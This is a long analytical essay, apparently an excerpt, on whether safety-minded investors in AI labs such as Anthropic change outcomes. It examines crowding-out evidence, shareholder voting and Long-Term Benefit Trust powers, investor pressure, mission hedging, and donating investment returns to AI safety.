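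Cumming and MacIntosh (2006), in *Crowding out private equity*, found evidence in data up to 2001 that Canada's labour-sponsored funds had displaced other venture funds. A 2016 follow-up on the Oxford Faculty of Law blogs reports very similar results with data up to 2011. The Fraser Institute, a Canadian think tank, goes further in *The Failure of Labour Sponsored Funds*. It cites evidence that the funds may have reduced total venture money, at a cost to taxpayers of about C$300 million in 2006.

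A subsidy can reduce total venture investment if it drives up share prices. Say a start-up's shares will probably be worth C$10 million in a year. A private fund that wants a 25% return can pay up to C$8 million for them. If the government refunds 20% of what savers put into a labour-sponsored fund, that fund can pay C$10 million while its savers still pay only C$8 million. If the private fund loses enough deals this way, its managers may raise a smaller fund next time, or none, and the private money that leaves can exceed the subsidised money that came in. The labour-sponsored funds also had to invest quickly, which *The Changing Latitude* suggests made them crowd out more private money.

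Investment Executive reported that a trade association disputed the academics' account, citing another study in which labour-sponsored funds had outperformed institutional venture funds over ten years. That comparison helps show how well savers did, but not whether other investors would have funded the same companies.

#### Why the results differ

Some of the difference probably comes from how the programmes worked. In the companies that did well in the cross-country study, government money came alongside private investors who were also risking their own money. Canada's funds competed with private funds and could offer more because of their tax breaks. *Government Sponsored versus Private Venture Capital* (Brander, Egan and Hellmann, 2008) found "suggestive evidence" of crowding out in Canada. It shares two of its three authors with the cross-country study, so the results are less likely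 to differ only because different researchers did the analysis.

American tax credits for angel investors had a similar weakness. They increased the number of angel investments by about 18% but don't seem to have led to more high-tech companies or jobs, according to NBER's overview. Investors often claimed the credit for deals they would have made anyway. A subsidy for buying shares pays out whether or not the company needed another buyer, unlike a grant to a company that can't find money.

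A large group of safety-minded investors who accepted low returns could push commercial funds out of an AI lab's rounds, as the Canadian funds did in their market. That result was a failure for Canada, but it would have met Tallinn's aim of displacing investors who don't care about safety.

### Why correlations can mislead

Development finance institutions are government-backed investors that put about $90 billion a year into projects in poorer countries, mostly on commercial terms. *The Elusive Quest for Additionality* (Carter, Van de Sijpe and Calel, 2021) tests whether researchers can tell from the data they usually have how much of this money displaces private investment.

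Carter and colleagues simulated 90 countries over 20 periods, with 50 possible projects per country in each period. Private investors funded every project whose expected return was high enough. In one version, development institutions chose from the same profitable projects, so every dollar they invested displaced a private dollar. Carter and colleagues then ran a standard regression on the simulated data. On average, it estimated that each dollar from a development institution raised total investment by $3.50, when the true figure was zero.

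The error arises because both kinds of investor respond to the same opportunities. When a country has a good year, it has more profitable projects, so both invest more, and the development money appears to have attracted the other money.

In another version, the institutions took only projects that private investors would refuse, so each dollar added a full dollar, but the regression estimated that each dollar reduced total investment by $2.36. In good years fewer projects fell below the private investors' standard, so development money shrank as private money grew. Adding a measure of the projects' visible quality brought the estimates closer to the truth, but even a perfect measure gave 0.21 where the true effect was zero and 0.75 where it was one.

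These simulations weaken both the evidence that government venture capital attracts private money and the evidence that it drives private money away. Government and private funds may both choose good companies, which would make government money seem to attract private money. A public fund that is active mainly where private investors are scarce would seem to drive them away. Brander and colleagues tried to rule out such explanations in 2010 with instrumental variables, a method that relies on changes in funding unrelated to a company's quality. But good instruments are hard to find. Carter and colleagues tried using changes in a funder's total budget, and the estimates were unreliable when budgets grew in response to good opportunities. The budgets of wealthy technology investors would have a similar flaw, because they tend to grow when technology shares rise, which is also when venture funds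 have the most to spend.

Looking at individual deals doesn't solve the problem. In one simulation, development institutions funded 1,200 projects, and a researcher checked whether private investors usually backed projects of that kind. The check classified 872 (73%) as additional, meaning that private investors wouldn't have funded them, although none were. Private investors seemed uninterested in such projects only because the development institutions had funded them first.

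Anthropic's first announcement listed no venture firms, but this is ambiguous in the same way, since the founders may have filled the round with investors they preferred. Midha's account is more useful than the investor list because it describes firms that turned down the chance to invest.

Carter and colleagues are also wary of testimony. Entrepreneurs tend to think plenty of people would want to back them, and investors who hear about a success may sincerely believe they would have backed it. In a post for the Center for Global Development, Carter wrote of additionality that "we don't know the answer, and probably never will". By the time the paper came out, he was working for the UK's development finance institution, which benefits if nobody expects proof of additionality. But the simulations also show that real additionality can look like harm, which is an inconvenient result for such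 an institution.

### From energy start-ups to AI labs

Howell compared 1,872 applicants near the funding cutoff. Only about half a dozen labs are comparable with Anthropic, and nobody ranked them and gave safety-minded money only to those above a cutoff. With so few labs, one unusually good team could account for the whole difference between the labs that got such money and those that didn't.

The sums also differ greatly. In 2012 the Department of Energy spent about $150 million on 368 grants, not much more than Anthropic raised in its Series A. Even in 2026 a single grant is limited to $305,000 in the first phase and $2 million in the second, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a demonstration that a wave-power device works, but would hardly have paid for a competitive AI model.

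Anthropic's founders had less to prove than the companies in Howell's study because they had already built GPT-3. An investor who understood it didn't need a $150,000 test to see that they were capable. An early investor in Anthropic should therefore have made less difference than the Department of Energy did, though the gap would be smaller if most venture firms hadn't heard of GPT-3. Howell's pattern also suggests that outside money mattered less in a record year for venture capital such as 2021. But venture funds with plenty of money for software companies may not want to spend it on a research lab with no product.

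There is less evidence on late rounds. None of these studies looks separately at companies that were turning investors away, as Anthropic was in 2026. Howell estimates the effect of a grant on companies close to the cutoff for getting one, and most of the companies she studied never raised venture capital. Her results support the view that extra money does less for a company that can already raise it, but they can't be used to estimate how much less it does in a round with bids for six times the money it needs.

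The funders in these studies also didn't choose companies for safety. The Department of Energy judged applicants on their science, their ability to do the work at reasonable cost and their commercial prospects. Researchers counted patents, sales and later funding as successes. A large effect on growth would still leave it uncertain whether funding an AI lab helps or harms safety.

Carter and colleagues suggest that funders stop asking for proof and estimate the probability that their money is additional. They write the expected benefit of an investment as

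Δ + πΩ

where π is that probability, Ω is the good that the project does, which the funder can claim only if the project needed its money, and Δ is the good the funder does either way, such as by holding the company to higher standards. The 20% chance that nobody else would have supplied Tallinn's $50 million is a guess at π. The studies of grants are a reason to set π higher for an early round than for a late one, and higher when private money is scarce. In a late round with far more bids than shares, π is close to zero, and nearly all the good an investor can do has to come from Δ.

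## Whether it matters who the shareholders are

An investor who joins a round that would have filled anyway still holds shares that someone else would have held. Jaan Tallinn relied on this when he put more than $100 million into over 100 start-ups to "displace money that doesn't care". By 2023 he had concluded that "Plan A failed". He told Semafor that he saw a "dissonance" between the labs' private concern about AI and their reluctance to act on it in public.

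His main example was the pause letter that Anthropic hadn't signed. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, answered that the company's policy is not to sign petitions. The letter is a poor test of Tallinn's plan, though. It suggests that an investor who may have started with about a tenth of the company couldn't get it to support a pause, but displacing other investors could still have been worthwhile if a venture fund holding the same shares would have pushed Anthropic to take more risks.

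For a change of shareholder to affect a lab's decisions through votes, three things must be true:

- The shares carry votes or other rights.
- The displaced investor would have used those rights differently.
- The stake is large enough to affect a decision.

### Votes and directors before the listing

Some of Anthropic's largest early investors, including FTX, couldn't vote, so no shareholder vote would have changed if a hedge fund had taken FTX's place. Anthropic sold both voting and non-voting shares in 2023, and outsiders couldn't tell from public documents which investors held which.

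Leading a round could bring more influence than votes alone. According to Semafor, Tallinn turned down a board seat and argued for Luke Muehlhauser instead, who had once run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Tallinn wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". A venture firm in his position would probably have wanted one of its own partners on the board, as Spark Capital did in 2023. This is the clearest case at Anthropic of a safety-minded investor using a right differently from the investor he may have displaced. But Tallinn had this influence because he led the first round, and an ordinary 1% holder would not have had the same say.

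Board members also keep their seats only as long as the company's owners allow. Tallinn was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, a London AI lab, before Google bought it in 2014.

Anthropic's shareholders chose fewer of its directors over time. In 2023 the company set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, five people with no financial stake in Anthropic, to elect a growing part of the board. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reported in May 2024 that the Trust elected one of five directors and would elect three by November. That would leave two for the holders of voting shares.

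Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, which lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But the company explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form doesn't make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders. Anthropic meant the Trust to fill that gap.

### The power to overrule the Trust

Before the listing, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, calls this "a kind of failsafe" that protects shareholders.

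Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call it a "kill switch" and offer a reason for it. They know of only three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that sold shares to profit-seeking investors and then let self-appointed guardians give up profits for a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests. In 2021 the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, against the wishes of its owner Unilever, that they would not renew their Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything needed to sell the ice cream in Israel permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

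Fried and Reiter think a kill switch makes that kind of failure less likely but also leaves guardians less able to resist investors. The size of the second effect depends on how many votes the switch requires. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post that quotes the company's charter, shows that this threshold changed a year after the Trust gained its full powers in November 2024.

According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an automated check of the charter, shareholders could overrule the Trust before November 2025 with either 75% of the votes or separate majorities of the founders' shares, the Series A shares and the other preferred shares. From November 2025, the general threshold was 85%, and the alternative route required 75% of the founders' voting shares, among other approvals.

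A group with just over 15% of the votes could therefore block the general route in its last year. According to Financial Express, each of the seven founders held 3.6% or 3.7% of the ordinary voting shares just before the listing, or about 25% together. If they held a similar share of the votes earlier in 2026, no group of investors could have removed the Trust while the founders were united against it. Other shareholders' votes mattered mainly if the founders wanted to weaken the Trust and needed help. In that case, safety-minded holders with just over 15% could have blocked the general route.

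The Series A investors had an extra safeguard, at least until November 2025. Later rounds reduced their percentage of the company but not their percentage of the Series A shares. If Tallinn supplied $50 million of the $124 million, as guessed earlier, he would have had 40% of that class however many new shares Anthropic sold. The safety-minded investors probably had a majority of the class and could have blocked the route that needed its approval. The founders could still have proceeded without that approval by collecting 75% of all votes.

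Shareholders may also have been able to defend the Trust in court. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post questioning how much the Trust could do against shareholders, quotes the lawyers as saying that shareholder groups can enforce the Trust agreement if they have held a large enough stake for long enough. A patient investor who cares about the mission seems more likely to use this right than a fund that plans to sell. The lawyers did not give the percentage or the period, so it is hard to tell whether any safety-minded group qualified.

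### Five classes of shares

The November 2026 listing left outside investors with much less power. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* sets out the five classes of shares in the prospectus:

- Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each.
- The single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A company whose members are the seven founders holds it.
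- Class T belongs to the Trust, which uses it to elect and remove a majority of the board.
- Class N shares have no votes except where the law requires them, and strategic partners hold most of them.
- Class E gives employees other than the founders a vote on a few special matters.

Class A holders together have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, so they cannot outvote the founders' Class F shares. The prospectus warns that they can't swing a vote "regardless of how they vote", according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. Each founder also owns Class A shares worth about 1.6% of the total vote, so the founders have roughly 61% when they agree. Selling new shares doesn't dilute Class F, as thezvi notes.

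Google and Amazon hold non-voting Class N shares, so a safety-minded investor who took the place of either would be replacing an owner who couldn't vote. If she bought their existing Class N shares, those shares would generally convert to Class A, which would give her votes, but not enough to outweigh Class F.

An ordinary shareholder also can't control the Trust. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly but can replace the directors who make up most of the board. thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, and reports that employees' votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. If that reading is right, the founders no longer need outside investors' help to overrule the Trust.

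The table shows what an investor with 1% of the voting shares could contribute under each arrangement. The rows on overruling the Trust use the general route.

| Decision | Votes needed | What a 1% holder contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vote before the listing | Majority | 1% of the votes |
| Overruling the Trust, until November 2025 | 75% | About 1/25 of a blocking group |
| Overruling the Trust, November 2025 to the listing | 85% | About 1/15 of a blocking group |
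| Ordinary vote after the listing | Majority, including the founders' 50.1% | 0.5% of the votes, which can't change the result if the founders' share votes |
| Electing the Trust's directors | The Trust decides | Nothing |
| Ordinary vote if the founders' share ends | Majority | 1% of the votes |

A 1% stake also became far more expensive. At the valuations published for the Series A, 1% of Anthropic cost about $5 million to $6 million. The founders' holdings imply roughly 7.5 billion Class A shares after the listing, so 1% of them cost about $6.2 billion at the offering price. This was about a thousand times as much for a stake that carried half the share of the vote. Our entrepreneur's $100 million bought about 0.016% of Class A and 0.008% of the general vote.

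#### If the founders leave

If fewer than three founders remain at Anthropic for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins that ends the founders' control. After the transition, Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without payment. Class A holders would then have all the general votes, including those for directors the Trust doesn't choose.

Even then, shareholders would need time to change the board. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that directors would serve three-year terms, with only about a third up for election at a time. The Trust would continue to choose the majority. An investor who wants votes then can also wait and buy shares on the exchange closer to the time, unless she expects them to become much more expensive.

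The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders' company is meant to insulate Anthropic's leaders from market forces. This arrangement limits careful shareholders as much as careless ones. Replacing a hedge fund with a safety-minded investor prevents little harm if the founders stay committed to safety, because the hedge fund couldn't outvote them. If the founders lose that commitment, safety-minded holders of Class A shares can't outvote them either.

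### How the displaced investor would have voted

Votes had more value before Class F existed, though probably not much for a small holder. Suppose our entrepreneur had 1% of the votes on a proposal that needed a majority, and thought the other shareholders' support was equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60% of all votes. Her vote would decide the result only if their support fell between 49% and 50%, which is a 5% chance.

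Her investment has a 5% chance of changing the result if the investor she displaced would certainly have voted the other way. If there was only a one in five chance of that, the probability falls to 1%. It would be smaller still if most shareholders supported the proposal, as they do in many private company votes.

Commercial investors seem to use their contractual rights for their own benefit. Ewens, Gorbenko and Korteweg (2018) estimated that giving investors board seats in a start-up's first venture round usually reduced the company's value but increased the investors' share of it. These estimates concern financial value, so they don't show whether a venture firm on Anthropic's board would have made the company less careful. They suggest, though, that a displaced venture firm might have used its rights in ways the founders disliked.

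The record of safety-minded investors is less clear. Critics of Anthropic report that Dustin Moskovitz left talks with Dario Amodei believing the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI capabilities. Some employees later said that this had been a priority at the time, but never a commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Moskovitz may have misunderstood, but there is no sign that he had a contractual right to hold Anthropic to what he thought it had promised, so in that respect he was no better placed than an investor who didn't care about safety.

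### What founders pay for the investors they prefer

Founders who want particular owners may have to sell them shares more cheaply. Hsu (2004), in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?*, measured this using 51 start-ups connected with an entrepreneurship course at MIT. Each had received more than one offer in its first professional round, 148 in total. Hsu compared offers to the same company to separate the effect of the investor from the quality of the start-up.

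Only 43% of these companies accepted the offer with the best financial terms. Those that turned it down gave up, on average, an amount equal to a third of the valuation they accepted. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a venture firm with a strong reputation, which Hsu measured mainly by how many deals the firm had done in the start-up's industry. These firms bought shares at a discount of 10% to 14%.

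Most of these rounds took place between 1998 and 2000, when venture firms were competing hard for internet companies. The founders were also paying for business help, such as introductions to customers and senior staff. Hsu's results show that founders will accept a lower price to get the investor they want, but not how much they would pay for one who worries about AI.

Tallinn thought Anthropic might have been able to get a better valuation elsewhere in 2021. If so, Hsu's discount gives a rough idea of what the founders gave up. At the higher published valuation of $623 million, assuming it includes the new money, the $124 million round bought 19.9% of the company. If the valuation before the new money was 10% to 14% below what a venture firm would have offered, the same sum from that firm would have bought only 17.6% to 18.3%.

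The founders and other existing owners would then have given up an extra 1.6 to 2.3 percentage points of Anthropic, worth $10 million to $14 million at the time. If later rounds diluted that stake by half, which is a guess, it would be worth $12 billion to $17 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The founders couldn't have expected anything like that in 2021, so the smaller figure is a better measure of how much they cared.

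Such a sacrifice would be better evidence of the founders' motives than a mission statement, because it would have cost them money. But they may have wanted mainly to keep control, as founders often do, and an investor who is unlikely to interfere helps with that whether or not they care about safety. There may also have been no discount. If Midha is right that nearly every venture firm refused, Tallinn may have made the best offer they had.

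Proof of a discount would also mean that each investor deserves less credit. Founders willing to give up $10 million to avoid pressure from venture capital would probably have looked for another investor like Tallinn if he had declined. If they found none, they might have sold non-voting shares to a commercial investor, as they later did with FTX.

### Pressure without votes

Anthropic's first shareholders most plausibly mattered through their expectations, which a count of votes leaves out. A young lab needs its investors to keep funding it, so their expectations can affect its plans even if they never vote. If those investors want a product, the founders have a reason to release one without being told to.

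Events at OpenAI in 2023 show how much power investors can have without controlling the board. A nonprofit board that didn't answer to shareholders fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. TIME reports that he was back five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, and from venture capitalists and staff who owned equity. Two of the three remaining directors who had fired him resigned.

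Fried and Reiter cite the legal scholar Gad Weiss, who argues that venture funds can use the same kind of leverage between rounds to make an AI start-up give safety a lower priority. In a memo on Gulf investors, Dario Amodei similarly acknowledged that his own hope of future investment could give them some soft power.

Anthropic faced little pressure from investors to release a product in its first two years. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and has written that it chose to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it. Its funding that year came mainly from people who worried about AI or had ties to Bankman-Fried. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November, and the race to sell chatbots began. If venture funds had owned a fifth of Anthropic and expected a product, Claude might have come out that summer and started the race a few months earlier. That would have mattered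 more than any shareholder vote Anthropic is known to have held.

The founders still made the decision, and they might have made it with other shareholders too. Tallinn himself says they picked their investors to protect a strategy they already had. Anthropic released Claude to the public in 2023, the year venture firms and Google put in large sums. The release could have been a response to pressure from commercial investors or to ChatGPT, which had by then changed the market for every lab, and the timing fits both explanations.

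Replacing investors also leaves other sources of commercial pressure in place. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees paid in shares "superstakeholders", on the grounds that they will care more about profit than about a company's social mission. Anthropic's employees had shares or options regardless of who led the Series A.

The early shareholders may have had a longer-lasting effect through the rules Anthropic adopted while they still owned a large share of it. Investors who shared the founders' worries had little reason to oppose the Long-Term Benefit Trust, while some venture firms refused to invest because of the company's unusual structure. But Spark and others invested in the year Anthropic created the Trust, so Anthropic didn't need all its owners to be safety-minded for them to accept it. Profit-seeking investors may instead have influenced the Trust's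 details, such as the power to overrule the trustees.

An investor in a late round is much less likely to relieve the pressure on a lab. Anthropic's staff now hold shares with a daily price, and customers, lenders and chip suppliers all affect what the company can afford. If the entrepreneur takes $100 million of shares from a hedge fund and promises never to complain about a delayed model, the other shareholders can still sell when they hear of the delay.

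## Investing in order to give the returns to AI safety

An investor who can't change what a lab does may still affect who gets its profits. In the 2025 exchange about Anthropic's first round, Jaan Tallinn summed up his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He was open to a better policy, but said it would have to account for three facts: well-known AI founders can raise money without him, he gives more when he is richer, and the world needs his giving more if AI advances faster.

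Displacing another investor is an advantage for this policy. If a venture fund would otherwise have bought Tallinn's shares, the lab has the same money either way, and profits that the fund's backers would have kept can pay for safety research. Tallinn seems to have wanted to take another investor's place without adding money that would speed up AI. The Argentine business newspaper Ámbito reports in *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* that he asked Dario Amodei to look for offers from venture capital firms before closing the Series A. But if most venture firms really turned Anthropic down, Tallinn may have had few investors to displace.

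### The calculation

The returns effect, R, is

R = I × (m − k) × d × g

where I is the sum invested, m is what each dollar in the lab's shares becomes, k is what it would have become in the next-best investment, d is the fraction of the extra profit that the investor donates, and g is the good done by one more dollar of safety grants.

Suppose our entrepreneur's $100 million triples in a lab's shares and would have doubled in an index fund. She ends up $100 million richer than she would have been. If she donates half of that difference, safety groups get an extra $50 million. Her total profit is $200 million, but she could have earned and donated the first $100 million without investing in an AI lab.

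The formula assumes that the investor she displaces would have given nothing to AI safety. This is fair for most hedge funds, but less so for Anthropic's first round, where others who shared Tallinn's worries might have taken his place. If there was a 50% chance that his replacement would have donated just as much, his returns effect is halved.

### An early stake and a late one

Tallinn's exact stake in Anthropic is not public (Mint, *Who is Jaan Tallinn?*), and estimates of it differ by billions of euros (Äripäev, *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi*, 2026). According to Ámbito, he paid $60 million over the Series A and B and owned 1.15% of the company after the Series H, worth $11.1 billion. CzechCrunch values the stake at $15.6 billion at the listing price of $83, and Ámbito values it at $21 billion when trading opened at $111.50. Both figures fit a holding of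 about 188 million shares.

If $50 million of Tallinn's money went into the Series A at a valuation of $623 million, as guessed earlier, it bought 8% of the company. He told Äripäev in 2025 that several later rounds had heavily diluted his stake, and a fall from 8% to 1.15% would mean he kept about a seventh of it. He may also have sold shares or put less into the first round. But if the figures are right, halving the founders' discount to allow for dilution, as assumed earlier, was far too little, and the shares they gave up would be worth $3 billion to $5 billion today, not $12 billion to $17 billion.

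Anthropic's valuation rose about 2,400-fold between the Series A and the listing, while each dollar Tallinn invested became about $260. Valuation growth also overstates the return on a late stake. Fortune reported a valuation of $965 billion for the Series H in May 2026, and the valuation at the listing six months later was 55% higher. Tallinn's shares rose only 41%, from $11.1 billion to $15.6 billion, because the company had issued more shares in between. A dollar invested in the Series H should also have grown by about 41%.

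The table assumes that the next-best investment doubled between 2021 and the listing and earned nothing between May and November 2026, and that the investor donates half of the extra profit.

| For each dollar invested | Early stake (Series A and B) | Late stake (Series H) |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the listing price | $260 | $1.41 |
| Value in the next-best investment | $2 | $1 |
| Extra profit | $258 | $0.41 |
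| Extra grants | $129 | $0.20 |

On these assumptions, Tallinn's $60 million produces about $7.7 billion of extra grants. An investor in the Series H would have had to supply about $38 billion, more than half of the round, to produce as much. This difference doesn't depend on whether Tallinn's money helped the lab, because he would have $15.6 billion to give away even if he had displaced a venture fund dollar for dollar.

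The late investor's gain is also fragile. According to Ámbito, the shares fell below $83 on November 24, less than a week after the listing. Someone who bought in the Series H would lose money if the price fell below about $59, and anyone who bought in the listing and hadn't sold already had a paper loss.

#### Hindsight and cheap shares

The $260 comes from one success. An investor deciding in 2021 had to allow for all the ways Anthropic could fail, and Tallinn himself reportedly didn't expect a profit. But even if every other outcome meant losing everything, a 1 in 130 chance of a 260-fold return would have had the same expected return as an index fund that doubled.

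If the market prices a lab's shares correctly, they should return no more on average than other investments with the same risk. Taking a hedge fund's place would then give the entrepreneur no extra money to donate, on average, however much profit the fund would have kept. The returns effect is positive only if the shares are underpriced, as they probably were in 2021 if most venture firms didn't know what GPT-3 was.

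Shares in an oversubscribed round may also be underpriced. In the November listing, an allotment of $100 million gained $17 million on the first day. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that buyers could trade these shares freely once the offering was over. The entrepreneur could have sold hers that afternoon and given away $17 million that the next bidder would otherwise have made, without making Anthropic any richer. But she would have had to sell at once, and $17 million is a small gain for the effort of finding $100 million.

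### Shares as a hedge

A donor might accept an ordinary return if the money arrived when it was most useful. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran 2017) calls this *mission hedging*. Suppose a foundation that fights lung cancer owns more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. If smoking increases, more people need the foundation's help, but its shares probably rise too, so it has more to spend.

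In Roth Tran's model, a foundation chooses its investments, and then some event changes both their value and the amount of harmful activity. The foundation spends everything it has on reducing the harm. Moving a dollar from asset B to asset A changes the expected good it does by

E[g] × E[rA − rB] + Cov(g, rA − rB)

where rA and rB are the returns on the two assets and g is again the value of one more dollar of grants, which now varies with events. The first term is the average extra return times the average value of a dollar. The second, a covariance, is positive if A tends to beat B when a dollar is worth most. A foundation that ignores it will own too little of the company it opposes, and one that sells out of that company on principle will own even less.

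In an invented example, fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. One million dollars of lab shares becomes $3 million if progress is fast and nothing if it is slow, while the same amount in an index fund becomes $1.5 million either way. A dollar of safety grants does 4 units of good if progress is fast and 1 unit if it is slow. The two investments have the same average return, but grants funded by the shares do 6 million units of good on average (0.5 × 3 × 4), while grants funded by the index fund do 3.75 million (0.5 × 1.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.5 × 1).

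#### The conditions

The result holds only if the shares do better when there is more of the harmful activity. Taken literally, mission hedging would favour shares in whichever lab the donor trusts least. The condition is plausible for AI labs as a group but less clear for Anthropic, which might prosper in a fairly safe world if customers and governments come to insist on careful AI.

Another dollar must also do more good when there is more harm to prevent. Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. The damage may accelerate, as when losing the last of a species' habitat does more harm than losing the first part. Or a given sum may remove a fixed fraction of the problem. For example, an advertising campaign that persuades a certain percentage of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

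Tallinn evidently thinks AI safety meets this condition, but fast progress also leaves less time to use the money. A grant can't turn a physics graduate into an experienced safety researcher in six months. If a dollar does 1 unit of good when progress is fast and 4 when it is slow, the lab shares in the example do 1.5 million units of good and the index fund still does 3.75 million.

Roth Tran's basic model also assumes that the investment doesn't itself increase the harmful activity. An investor in a round that others would have filled anyway comes close to meeting this condition, but the investors in Anthropic's Series A may not have met it. An early stake brings in far more money to give away but may have helped create the danger it is meant to hedge. A late stake is a better hedge in this respect, but it may earn very little.

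Where this is a worry, Roth Tran suggests keeping the holding small relative to the company, or buying an asset whose value rises and falls with the company's but which can't influence it. Her example is a tobacco-related medical device firm. A donor worried about AI could buy existing shares in chipmakers, which are also easier to sell. Roth Tran expects such substitutes to hedge less well.

The full model also subtracts any donations the foundation loses because of its investments, and any distaste its managers feel at profiting from harm. Tallinn is giving away his own money, so he has few donors to lose. Roth Tran found that 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011. She told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and would not suit a university, whose goals are too broad. A fund devoted to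 AI safety has a narrow enough goal for the strategy to suit it, provided the other conditions hold.

### What investors have given

Tallinn makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. His critic in the 2025 exchange counted $16 million of grants through the fund in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. Tallinn replied that this count left out about half of his philanthropy. If so, he gave about $80 million in 2024. At that rate, he would need almost a century to give away half of his stake at the listing price. To do it in ten years, he would have to give nearly ten times as much each year.

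The figure for d is therefore a guess, even for the investor who has explained his policy most fully. He also had reasons to invest besides giving away the profits. CzechCrunch quotes him telling Äripäev that he puts money into AI companies simply to be around and talk to people.

Tallinn said that Dustin Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn helped found, follow much the same policy. NDTV Profit reports that Moskovitz took part in the Series A through Open Philanthropy. If that is right, the profits belong to a grantmaker, although Anthropic's announcement named Moskovitz, not the organisation. Open Philanthropy funds causes other than AI safety, so even donating all the profits would not bring d to 1.

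Macroscopic Ventures is a nonprofit and can't pay its profits to private owners. FTX's stake went to repay its customers, so d turned out to be zero.

### Money that arrives too late

Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future", according to Kahawatungu, so shareholders can spend their profits only after selling. For more than five years, Tallinn owned shares that had no public market. When someone asked in the 2025 exchange whether he had taken any profit out of Anthropic, he answered that illiquidity was a big constraint on his giving. He conceded that his policy "does not work too well" if dangerous AI is very close.

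Tallinn still had to wait to sell freely after the listing. In a *lock-up*, existing shareholders agree not to sell for a set period after a company goes public. Boston 25 News' *A glossary to help understand what happens in an initial public offering*, an Associated Press guide, reports that holders of nearly all of Anthropic's shares accepted lock-ups of 180 days, and that the founders and certain other shareholders accepted 365 days. Ámbito adds that the longer limit applies to some holders with more than 0.5%. Tallinn has an estimated 1.15%, so he may have to wait until November 2027 to sell the last of his shares, six and a half years after the Series A.

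He may be able to sell some earlier. The schedule in Financial Express releases up to 1.6 billion shares in the first 76 days and up to 3 billion more by the 180th day, with others released after the company's quarterly results. But many holders will be free to sell at the same time, and the prospectus warns that this could push the price down.

To allow for delay, R can be multiplied by the chance that the money arrives in time. If the money has a 10% chance of becoming useless each year, about 53% of its expected value is left after six years (0.9^6), and the early stake's $129 of grants falls to about $69. That is still hundreds of times the figure for the late stake.

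Delay does more damage to the hedge, because money is most likely to come too late when AI advances fast. In the two-world example, suppose that fast progress makes the money useless by the time the lock-up ends. The shares are then worth $3 million in the fast world, where the donor can't sell them in time, and nothing in the slow world. The index fund, which she could sell on any working day, does more good even if safety grants are four times as valuable when progress is fast.

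Tallinn could instead have given his $60 million to safety groups in 2021, giving them six years to train people and build on the results before his Anthropic money arrived. But if he donates half of the stake, each dollar given in 2021 would have to do about as much good as $130 given later. Some early grants might do that much good, but probably not $60 million of them. For a Series H investor, immediate donations would have to do much less good to match investing, because her shares had gained only 41% by the listing and could easily lose that gain.

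### A fortune in one company

Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, partly to avoid signaling approval. He also worried that owning shares would bias his thinking and what he said about the company.

On the first day of trading, Ámbito put Tallinn's fortune at $22.4 billion, of which Anthropic made up $21 billion, or 94%. Each $10 fall in the share price costs him about $1.9 billion. If a government limited the size of AI training runs, Anthropic's shares might well fall, leaving him less money for grants, including grants to any group that had campaigned for the limit.

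He was still criticising the company in public in 2023, but his stake was worth far less then.

The people who hope for grants may be easier to influence. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that they "tend to reorient their programs toward where the money is". A safety group might avoid the project most likely to hurt the company that made its donors rich, even if nobody asks it to. Tallinn could reduce this problem by selling as soon as he is allowed to, but he would then lose the hedge.

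### Everyone else's Anthropic money

Tallinn's stake is much smaller than what others have promised to give away. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that all seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company has committed another 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and it matches donations of shares by its employees, about half of whom take part. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, that is $300 billion, about 19 times Tallinn's stake.

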